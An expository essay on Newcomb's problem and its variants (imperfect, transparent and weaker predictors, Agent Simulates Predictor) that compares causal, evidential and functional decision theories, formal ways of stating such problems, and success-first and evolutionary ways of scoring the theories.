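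Once the agent has seen that box B is full, she gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only box B. Because she already knows what the predictor did, taking both is worth $1,000 more whether the error rate e is 40% or one in a trillion.

If e is exactly zero, CDT still gives an answer but EDT doesn't, because taking both boxes on seeing a full box then has probability zero.

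As the predictor's error rate e shrinks towards zero, the values of the two policies move smoothly towards $1,000,000 and $1,000. But once the agent has looked, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every positive e, and when e is zero EDT has nothing to compare. Adding a tiny error rate gives a follower of EDT a verdict, but that verdict can't approximate her verdict for a perfect predictor, because she has none.

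A predictor's record may also be weaker evidence about e than it seems. The predictor forecasts how someone would respond to a full box, so the forecast is tested only when the box is full. In Arbital's story, everyone who saw a full box one-boxed. Some people who saw an empty box were indignant, presumably because they thought they would have one-boxed too. According to the article, they were probably wrong about themselves, given the predictor's accuracy in the cases that could be tested.

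But those cases can't directly show how often the predictor withholds the million from people who would have left the $1,000 behind. That error rate could differ from the rate at which it fills the box for two-boxers. One-boxing on a full box is still the better policy as long as the sum of the two rates is below a threshold slightly under 1.

### The driver who draws a number

Leong's imperfect driver, from *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, gives anyone a lift if he draws a 1 from the numbers 1 to 10,000, and otherwise predicts perfectly. In Leong's units, the expected costs are:

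- Always pay: 50.
- Never pay: 0.0001 × 0 + 0.9999 × 1,000,000 = 999,900.

Leong argues that a hitchhiker might behave differently towards a perfect driver than towards one with a tiny chance of error. This is an objection to treating the perfect driver as though he could err, so that even a hitchhiker who never pays could reach town.

Suppose a hitchhiker pays drivers who can't be wrong but keeps her money if there is any chance that the driver made a mistake. If a perfect driver bases his decision on what she would do with a driver who errs once in 10,000 times, he leaves her in the desert because she wouldn't pay that driver, even though she would have paid him.

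The objection shows that the substitution can give the wrong forecast, but not that a hitchhiker *should* treat the two drivers differently. She doesn't know whether her driver drew a 1. If he did, the lift didn't depend on her, and she would lose nothing by keeping her money. If he drew any other number, he foresaw her choice perfectly.

Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, argues that CDT, EDT and theories like FDT all combine the case in which the driver was right and the case in which he was wrong in the same way. They also agree about the case in which he was wrong. Any disagreement must come from the case in which he was right, so a small chance of error can't remove it.

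The hitchhiker might reply that she is already in town, so if she keeps her money, the driver must have drawn a 1, and keeping it was the right choice. Soares answers that this treats the driver's accuracy as up to her, when in fact he drew the number without regard to anything she would do. But a hitchhiker who follows EDT can accept that and still take her refusal to pay as evidence of a 1, so once she is in town, this case is as hard as the one with the full box.

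### Reading the future off the box

An omniscient predictor can give the agent information as well as money. *Newcomb Variant* (lsusr, 2023) describes two closed boxes. The agent keeps the contents of any box she opens. The predictor forecasts whether she would open the second box after finding $100 in the first. If she would, it leaves both boxes empty. If not, it puts $100 in each. She opens the first box and finds $100.

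lsusr's answer is that she should stop. Only a simulated agent could find $100 and open the second box, and doing so would end the simulation and kill her. A commenter called Ben objected that the simulation is about to end whatever she does. He thought the real reason to stop was that it transfers money to the agent outside the simulation.

Nesov pointed out in the comments that a predictor can often establish a fact about a computation without running it. If the predictor uses a proof instead of a simulation, perhaps nobody is in danger. But the case for stopping doesn't depend on a simulation, because an agent who would stop still earns $100 and one who would open the second box earns nothing.

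In the original post, lsusr swapped the two amounts by mistake, so the predictor put $100 in each box for agents who would open both. Such an agent gets $200, and one who would stop gets nothing. Ben argued for stopping until another commenter made him reread the rule, and then agreed that the agent should obviously open both. Their disagreement was about what the rule said, not about decision theory.

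lsusr also asked how an agent who hasn't opened either box could make at least $250. One commenter suggested opening the first box, waiting for that day's New York Yankees baseball game, and opening the second box only if the Yankees win. With the corrected amounts, finding $100 means that they won't win, and finding nothing means that they will. She can place a large bet before the game starts.

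Arbital gives a version for the transparent problem and credits it to Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. The agent decides that at the end of the day she will take one box if the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, has risen, and both boxes if it hasn't. If she sees a full box in the morning, she buys options that pay off when the index rises.

She has no control over the index. She controls whether the contents of the box depend on it, and this information has a price. If the index rises on half of all days, the boxes alone are now worth:

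- ½ × $1,000,000 + ½ × $1,000 = $500,500.

With a perfect predictor, she could have had $1,000,000 for certain, so her trades need to earn more than $499,500 on average. Arbital suggests that an advance prediction of this kind could easily be worth over a million.

An empty box is harder to use. It shows what she *would* have done at the end of the day if she had seen a full one, but in that case she would have bought different options. She can bet on a fall only if she is confident that her trades don't move the index and that she would have followed the same plan whether the box was full or empty.

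One commenter on *Newcomb Variant* noted that the trick works only if the predictor is willing to simulate the baseball game. Another worried that the agent might never get to open the second box, perhaps because she had died. The commenter who proposed the bet replied that, to an omniscient predictor, a plan that depends on today's game is no different from one that depends on yesterday's game when the agent hasn't looked up the score.

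That is a good reply about the predictor's ability, but the agent might die, so she can infer from the $100 only that she won't open the second box. A Yankees defeat is one of several possible reasons.

### A copy, or less than a copy

Predicting the S&P 500 requires knowing about much more than the agent. How much a predictor must know about the agent herself is also disputed. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls predicting her choice "you-complete". He thinks a predictor can do it reliably only with a simulation so detailed that it is another copy of her. In his view, anyone who wants to think of the choice as free should then imagine two entities, separated in space and time but tied together, with the same interests.

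*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a closed-box problem of this type, in which the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts and is almost always right. The agent may be the real participant or the simulated one, and in either case her counterpart may take one box or both, so there are four possible states.

Suppose the agent wants the real participant to leave with as much money as possible, and let s be the probability that the agent is the simulation. One-boxing puts $1,000,000 in box B if she is the simulation, while two-boxing gains $1,000 if she is the real participant. So even a follower of CDT should take one box if s × $1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × $1,000, that is, if s is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

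Soares thinks a predictor can forecast an agent's choice with much less than a full copy of her. He imagines a predictor called Omicron, which can't work out what she would draw if asked for a picture, but can easily work out whether she would take one box or two. Omicron made its forecast without reproducing her whole mind, though it may well have reproduced her procedure for deciding simple problems. In Soares's view, only that procedure controls what is in the box.

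Replacing a full simulation with Omicron leaves FDT's advice unchanged, because the forecast still depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure, but it may change CDT's. If Omicron's calculation contains nobody who could wonder whether she is real, s is zero and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

It also matters how firmly the agent has settled on a way of deciding. Omicron can easily predict the choice of someone who adopted a decision theory years ago and simply applies it. Someone who is still wavering is harder to predict, because her mood or an argument she heard that morning may sway her.

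A commenter replying to Soares pointed out that Omicron might know what each theory recommends without knowing which one an agent will adopt. She then can't influence Omicron's forecast by becoming a one-boxer, so the forecast gives her no incentive to become one. An agent can also make herself unpredictable by tying her choice to the S&P 500, and the standard rule doesn't specify what Omicron should do with an agent it can't predict.

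### A predictor weaker than the agent

In Gary Drescher's problem *Agent Simulates Predictor*, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so she can run it and find out what it forecast. She then knows what is in box B, and two-boxing looks $1,000 better whatever she has found. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can foresee this by reasoning about her in general terms, so it leaves the box empty.

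*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise with a model by Slepnev and a companion case. One party searches for proofs of any length in PA. The other searches only for proofs up to some large length N, but in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound.

The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and fills or empties the box accordingly. If it finds none, it leaves the box empty. The agent looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and performs the first act for which it finds one. Swapping the two methods of search changes the result:

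| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's search | PA, unlimited length | ZFC, up to length N |
| Agent's search | ZFC, up to length N | PA, unlimited length |
| Agent's choice | one box | both boxes |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC, it can prove that it takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does. So it knows that the box is full exactly when it one-boxes. It finds no proof that any act pays $1,001,000, then finds a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

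When the agent uses PA, the predictor's search has a definite end, so the agent can follow it step by step and see how it comes out:

1. If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and the agent takes both boxes.
2. If the predictor leaves the box empty, PA proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and that no act pays more. The agent takes both boxes again.
3. The predictor can prove all this in ZFC, so it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.

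A commenter on the model suggested that the agent may be right to take both boxes, because PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent and so the agent doesn't know that the predictor's proofs are reliable. But the commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing would pay nothing and never proves that it would pay $1,000,000.

An agent that has run the predictor is in much the same position as Ruth, who can see into the box. A follower of UDT who sees the million still leaves the $1,000 behind, because she treats what she sees as an input to a policy she has already judged. She has no similar way to treat a forecast she has calculated, which becomes a fixed fact that her choice no longer seems to affect. She would do better if she could ignore the forecast or avoid calculating it, but nobody has a satisfactory general rule for when to do so.

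More computing power can hurt an agent in bargaining too. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game between a human and an agent that follows UDT and can simulate the human completely. Each writes a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human can write 9. The agent foresees this, and its best reply is to write 1.

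In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Leong asked whether an agent should be expected to do well in such cases. Some problems are plainly unfair, such as one that punishes everyone except those who choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not how she decides it. But in Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor can forecast the choice reliably only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so how she decides also matters.

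One commenter answered that a problem is fair if it captures something about real life, and that this one was meant to capture an aspect of bargaining. Leong replied that real life can be unfair. The commenter also saw no sign that the problem was impossible to solve. If one theory does well on such problems and another does well on all others, an agent could work out which kind of problem she faces and use the theory that suits it.

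Another commenter had defined several classes of fair problem for UDT, but none of them included this problem or covered ordinary programs without an oracle. A further suggestion was to repeat the game many times with a predictor that learns from earlier rounds. The predictor would eventually learn the agent's policy, whatever code produced it, so only the policy would matter. This makes the problem look fairer, but only because the predictor has a record of earlier rounds, which the original predictor lacks.

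### Are these real decision problems?

Some philosophers think adding details can't rescue these problems. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its classic formulation, spent years trying to make sense of Newcomb's problem. According to Slezak's *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005), he decided in 2004 that it was not a genuine decision problem. He compared such problems to M. C. Escher's endless staircase, where each part looks fine but the whole could not be built.

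Slezak tries to pinpoint the flaw in the problem by imagining an agent who chooses the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, while the predictor forecasts whatever she chooses. She therefore chooses the opposite of what she chooses. He compares this to the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and concludes that the problem has no right answer.

His argument works for the contrarian who faces an open box and the simpler filling rule, but not for the other three policies in that table, each of which has at least one consistent outcome. If the box is closed, the agent can't see the forecast, so she can't reliably choose the opposite. She can only try to outwit the predictor, and there is no contradiction if she fails.

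Slezak also describes how a laboratory experiment could present people with the choice. Electrical activity in the brain begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding to act. Electrodes on her scalp could detect this activity, and a computer could fill the box before she is aware of her decision. If this worked, Newcomb's problem would be less like Escher's impossible staircase than Jeffrey thought.

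But the experiment doesn't specify whether the early activity is the agent's decision or only a sign of what she is likely to do. If it is her decision, that decision causes the computer to fill the box, so a follower of CDT should take one box. If it is only a sign, and she can still change her mind, the money is already in place when she decides, so she should take both.

In *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) think that the usual story conflates two incompatible games. In one, the agent sets the probability of each act and the predictor sets how likely each forecast is given the act, so the agent should take one box. In the other, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast and the agent chooses independently of it, so the agent should take both.

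An agent cannot play both games at once. Suppose she takes both boxes three times in four, whatever the forecast, and the predictor has forecast two-boxing in 99% of the cases where she takes both. Since her choice is independent of the forecast, the predictor must also have forecast two-boxing in 99% of the cases where she takes *one* box, so it correctly predicts only 1% of her one-boxing choices. Wolpert and Benford show that this kind of conflict arises for almost any level of accuracy, so they consider the question of whether the predictor is perfect a distraction.

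They call a game "over-played" if some combination of the players' choices fits no set of probabilities, and "under-played" if some combination fits more than one. In either case the game fails to determine a result. The simpler filling rule has both defects, because the contrarian's policy fits no outcome and the policy of one-boxing only on a full box fits two. The complaint is justified here, and anyone who uses the rule has to add something to it.

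Wolpert and Benford's analysis is less convincing as a solution to the original problem because it uses only two variables, the forecast and the act. FDT's diagram has a third, the agent's decision procedure, with arrows to both. With that variable included, the forecast can come before the act and still be accurate without contradiction.

Followers of CDT don't need the act to be statistically independent of the forecast either. They can accept that nearly everyone who takes both boxes finds box B empty, and insist only that taking both doesn't cause it to be empty. Specifying the probabilities therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement about whether the agent should choose as if she were setting only her act or the output of her whole decision procedure.

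Other disputes disappear once the setup is specified. Whether a perfect predictor can handle a contrarian depends on the rule for filling the box, and so does whether a follower of UDT should leave the $1,000 beside an empty box. Commenters who imagine different rules, as Ben and his critic did, can stop arguing once they notice the difference. Whether CDT's advice changes because the agent might be a simulation depends on how the predictor works.

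But suppose two people agree that Ruth faces the standard rule, that the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, and that it made its forecast by studying her face. They will also agree that before she looked, one-boxing only on a full box was worth $990,010, compared with $11,000 for always two-boxing, and that now that she sees a full box, she will leave with $1,000 more if she takes both. They can still disagree about which comparison should guide her choice.

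## How to state such problems formally and compare agents in them

Newcomb's problem leaves open what the predictor would have forecast if the agent had chosen differently, so Fourny (2017) argues in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* that it is underspecified. Followers of CDT assume that the forecast would have been the same, while Fourny assumes that it would still have been correct. A record of thousands of correct forecasts fits both assumptions, because it covers only the choices that people actually made.

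The usual story also leaves out how much the predictor knows. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox*, imagines a predictor that works out the probability that the agent will one-box, then fills the closed box with exactly that probability. Hoang compares the two acts as EDT does, by conditioning on each. If the agent believes that the predictor knows nothing about her that she doesn't, she can work out the probability it used, which is her own probability that she will one-box. Choosing either act then gives her no more evidence about the box, so two-boxing is better. If she believes that the predictor knows almost everything about how she decides, one-boxing is better. So even a single theory can give opposite answers, depending on what the predictor is assumed to know.

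### A function from policies to forecasts

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, define a decision problem so that whoever writes it must say how the forecast varies with the agent's policy. Their definition has these parts:

- A set of states, some of which end the problem, and the probability of starting in each of the others.
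- A set of acts.
- A number of *dependants*, which are parts of the world whose behaviour may depend on the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a copy. One dependant acts in each state that doesn't end the problem.
- A rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the act.
- A payoff for each final state.
- A *dependence function* F, which takes the agent's policy and returns a policy for every dependant.

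The basic version has only one observation, but an appendix adds more, so that a policy can give a different response to each. That is enough to write down the transparent Newcomb problem. With the standard filling rule and a perfect predictor, it looks like this:

| State | Who acts | Policy that F supplies | "One box" leads to | "Both boxes" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (the start) | the predictor | Ruth's response to a full box | full box | empty box |
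| Full box | Ruth | her response to a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty box | Ruth | her response to an empty box | $0 | $1,000 |

The table still contains $1,001,000, but Ruth can't get it with any policy that fixes her act for each observation, because the policy also determines the top row.

Small changes to the top row produce other problems. If F gives the predictor Ruth's response to an *empty* box, we get the rule the commenters on *"Fake Options"* used. For a 99% accurate predictor, F can return Ruth's response 98% of the time and a coin toss the other 2%. But nobody can fill in the top row for a predictor that must always match what the agent really does, because no entry would be correct for the contrarian.

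The definition also forces a decision about agents who randomise. Suppose Ruth takes one box with probability p on seeing a full box, and takes both if box B is empty. The predictor and Ruth each draw an act from the same policy, but they draw separately, so even this predictor can be wrong about her. Her expected payoff is:

- p × (p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000) + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000 + p × $1,000,000 − p² × $1,000.

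A fair coin would earn her $500,750. The payoff keeps rising until p is 1, when she gets $1,000,000, so she gains nothing by randomising.

All of this assumes that F is given. Nesov's agent would have to prove the entry in the top row from the predictor's code, and an agent following FDT needs it in her diagram. Cooper and colleagues write it in. Writing it in protects their definition from spurious proofs and from slips of paper that happen to agree with the agent, but it doesn't help an agent who meets a predictor and has to work out F. They also deliberately leave open whether the dependence comes from prediction, copying or mere similarity.

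### What CDT recommends once F is known

F determines how much each policy earns on average, but a follower of CDT won't necessarily choose the best one. In the full-box state, she still gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. Cooper and colleagues ask whether suitable beliefs about where she is would change her choice. They let her think she might be any of the dependants. She weights each state by how often she expects it to occur and by how strongly the dependant there responds to her policy.

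For example, suppose Ruth sees a full box and expects to take only that one. The forecast state and the full-box state each occur once, so she thinks it equally likely that she is in either. If she is in the forecast state, one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. If she is really in front of the boxes, it costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore ahead by:

- ½ × $999,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,000.

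So even a follower of CDT leaves the $1,000 behind. This extends the argument that she might be a simulation so that it also covers predictors that don't simulate anybody. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she could identify with the forecast anyway, because it is certain to match her act. That is hard to accept if the forecast is only a driver's impression of her face.

They prove that if F has a derivative everywhere, a follower of CDT with these beliefs can always stick with the best policy. But she may also be able to stick with bad ones. In one of their examples, a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the policies she can stick with include cooperating with probability 0.88, which is the best policy, and with probability 0.36, which is the worst.

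The result also fails for some functions that jump. A function jumps, for example, when the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone with even the slightest chance of taking both. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a jump, a follower of CDT cannot accept the best policy under any reasonable beliefs about where she is. They call her beliefs reasonable if she gives some probability to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a state that never occurs.

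### Outcomes that could not survive a forecast

Fourny takes a different approach, which works for games between several players. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard solution in game theory, no player could do better by changing her own choice while the others' choices stay fixed. Fourny doesn't assume that they stay fixed. He assumes that all players choose rationally and forecast each other correctly, and that they would still have done so if any of them had chosen differently. He then eliminates the outcomes that could not come about if the players foresaw them.

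In one of his games, Rowena chooses a row and Colin chooses a column (the names are added here). Rowena's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom is Rowena's best choice whatever Colin does, and Colin's best reply to Bottom is Right. So the Nash equilibrium is Bottom and Right, which gives Rowena 5 and Colin 6.

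Fourny's method takes two rounds:

1. Rowena can guarantee herself at least 5 by choosing Bottom, and Colin can guarantee himself at least 3 by choosing Right. If either of them foresaw a payoff below that guarantee, they would choose differently. This leaves three outcomes: Top and Left (6, 8), Bottom and Centre (8, 5), and Bottom and Right (5, 6).
2. If only these three outcomes are possible, Top guarantees Rowena 6 and Left guarantees Colin 8. Only Top and Left gives both of them that much.

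Both players do better than in the Nash equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same method leads both players to cooperate, while in the Nash equilibrium both defect.

An obvious objection is that if Colin chooses Left, Rowena could get 7 instead of 6 by switching to Bottom. Fourny would answer that Colin would have foreseen this and not chosen Left, since he would have got nothing. But then Colin might have chosen Centre, which would give Rowena 8. The second round rules out Centre because Colin can get 8 from Left, but he gets 8 only if Rowena chooses Top, and in the objection she chooses Bottom.

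By the end, no outcome in the bottom row is left, so Rowena has no figure for what she would earn by choosing Bottom. Ruth had the same problem with two-boxing. Fourny says that if a player made such a choice, it would show that Fourny's assumptions about rationality and foresight didn't hold. That is consistent, but Rowena still doesn't know what she would give up by choosing Top.

Fourny proves that if players never randomise and no player is indifferent between two outcomes, at most one outcome survives. If one does, no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. In some games, such as Chicken, no outcome survives. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each would like the other to swerve. Once the crash is eliminated, each driver can count on a payoff of 3 for going straight, but no outcome gives both of them 3. Of 12 million three-by-three games that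 Fourny tried, about 9 million had a surviving outcome.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

Fourny's players do better than Nash's in the game above, and one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers. Many people take such results as evidence about which theory is right. Followers of EDT can ask followers of CDT, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks this is a good question but that it doesn't support EDT, because followers of both theories tend to end up poor when the boxes are open. He favours *success-first* theories, which are justified by how well their followers do across many problems.

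Greene compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests medicines. The pharmacist changes one thing, the treatment, and controls for everything else that might affect the patient. In Newcomb's problem, there are several things a decision theorist could change, and each gives a different test:

- Change the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, including the forecast. Two-boxing wins, whether box B is closed or open.
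- Change the act, but let the forecast vary along with it if the act is evidence about the forecast. One-boxing wins if box B is closed, and two-boxing wins if it is open.
- Change the theory that the agent follows. Theories that recommend one-boxing win in both cases.

In Greene's view, causal decision theorists who disagree about Newcomb's problem differ over whether to test acts or theories, not over how to define expected value.

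Greene takes the idea of judging rules by their results from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails", and both win a prize if they match. According to Greene, standard game theory recommends choosing at random, which wins half the time. Most people say "heads" and win far more often. Schelling concluded that whichever rule works best is the rational one, even if nobody can derive it from axioms.

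In Schelling's game, everyone agrees about who did well. In Newcomb's problem, that is part of the dispute. Imagine a thousand people with each of two policies, facing open boxes and a predictor that is right exactly 99% of the time:

| Policy | Those who see a full box | Those who see an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box only if full | 990 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get $1,000 each | $990,010 |
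| Always two-box | 10 people get $1,001,000 each | 990 people get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

One-boxers are much richer on average because nearly all two-boxers faced an empty box. But among people who saw a full box, two-boxers are $1,000 richer, and everyone who saw an empty box got the same amount. Defenders of two-boxers say it is unfair to compare someone offered $1 million with someone offered $1,000 and then blame the second person's choice. Gibbard and Harper concluded that irrational people will be rich if a good predictor rewards them richly.

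Supporters of the success-first view can reply that the two-boxers weren't unlucky, because the predictor left their boxes empty because of their policy. Comparing only people who saw the same box is like testing a vaccine only on people who caught the disease, which misses most of the vaccine's effect. This is a good reply if the question is which policy to have, but a weaker one if it is what to do in front of the boxes. A vaccine causes people to stay healthy, whereas the act of one-boxing doesn't cause anyone to fill the box.

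If the predictor is perfect, nobody who would take both boxes ever sees a full one. To test acts, the experimenter would have to fill the box for such people anyway, and the predictor would no longer be perfect. A defender of two-boxing can answer that controlled experiments often deliberately break a natural correlation to find out what causes what. But then the experiment no longer takes place in the situation Ruth was told she is in.

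In counterfactual mugging, which agents do better also depends on when scoring starts. Those who would pay do better if we count everyone who faces the coin toss, but those who would refuse do better if we count only the people who saw tails. Both groups face the same coin, so nobody can object to the comparison on that ground.

### Which problems should count?

A success-first theorist also has to choose which problems to compare agents in. Schwarz's demon in Newcomb's Revenge rewards people who would two-box in the original problem, and someone could invent a similar demon to punish the followers of any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to count only *fair* problems, in which the payoff depends on what the agent does and not on how she reasons.

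The dependence function F gives one way to make this precise. Its only input is the agent's policy, so two agents with the same policy get the same expected payoff, however they arrived at that policy. This excludes the problem that rewards only agents who choose alphabetically.

But it isn't obvious how much of a policy counts as "what the agent does". In the transparent problem, a two-boxer who sees an empty box gets only $1,000 because of how she would have responded to a *full* one. In Newcomb's Revenge, her payoff depends on how she would have responded to a different problem. If her policy covers both problems, F can describe the Revenge as easily as the transparent problem, and both are fair. Anyone who wants to count only the Revenge as unfair would have to explain why some responses she never gives should affect her payoff and others shouldn't.

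Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge another difficulty. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their example of an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while other agents may win, because the copy's act depends on her policy but not on theirs. Two agents in the same situation can therefore face different dependence functions. It might be fairer to compare Fiona with someone who faces a copy of himself, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for translating a problem from one agent to another.

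A good theory can't be required to always pick the best option. Hoang proves this with a row of closed boxes, say ten. A predictor knows how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each box, and it puts a prize in the first box she gives a probability of 10% or less. There is always such a box, so by her own estimate she has at most a 10% chance of choosing the prize. This shouldn't count against her theory, because no other theory would have given her better odds by her own estimate.

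### Letting the theories compete

Another way to compare theories is to let their followers compete and see which ones spread. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) coded an evolutionary environment where FDT competes directly against other theories. He also argues that FDT does well in more traditional games, and that its advantage isn't limited to a few odd problems.

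One of Topper's examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players get 7 each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. A follower of FDT cooperates with an exact twin, because she knows they will choose alike, and defects against a follower of CDT. A follower of CDT always defects.

These payoffs show what such a contest would depend on. Suppose a share f of the population follows FDT, the rest follow CDT, and players meet at random. If everyone can tell who follows which theory, the average payoffs are:

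- FDT: f × 7 + (1 − f) × 4 = 4 + 3f.
- CDT: 4.

FDT does better however rare it is. But suppose players can't tell whom they are facing. A follower of FDT then expects f × 7 + (1 − f) × 1 = 1 + 6f if her theory has her cooperate, and 4 if it has her defect. So she cooperates when more than half the population follows FDT. The averages are then:

- FDT: 1 + 6f.
- CDT: f × 10 + (1 − f) × 4 = 4 + 6f.

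Followers of CDT are now 3 points ahead. If the higher-scoring theory spreads, FDT's share of the population will fall to half. At that point its followers have no reason to cooperate, and both groups get 4 points. So whether FDT wins depends on whether its followers can recognise each other.

An evolutionary contest can show which theory spreads under particular conditions, but not that spreading is the right measure. It scores each theory as a whole, counting every advantage that its followers' policies bring them.

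### What would settle the scoring

The choice of score determines which policy wins, so more calculations won't settle the dispute. A definition of fairness that both sides could accept in advance would help. It would have to specify which of an agent's unused responses may affect her payoff, and when two agents count as facing the same problem even though it contains a copy of only one of them. It would then be a mathematical question whether one theory does at least as well as every other on all fair problems.

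Even a theory whose followers did best on every fair problem might not persuade someone who can see that the box is full. A success-first theorist would still have to give her a reason to judge her act by the theory behind it, and the reason can't simply be that the theory's followers tend to be rich.
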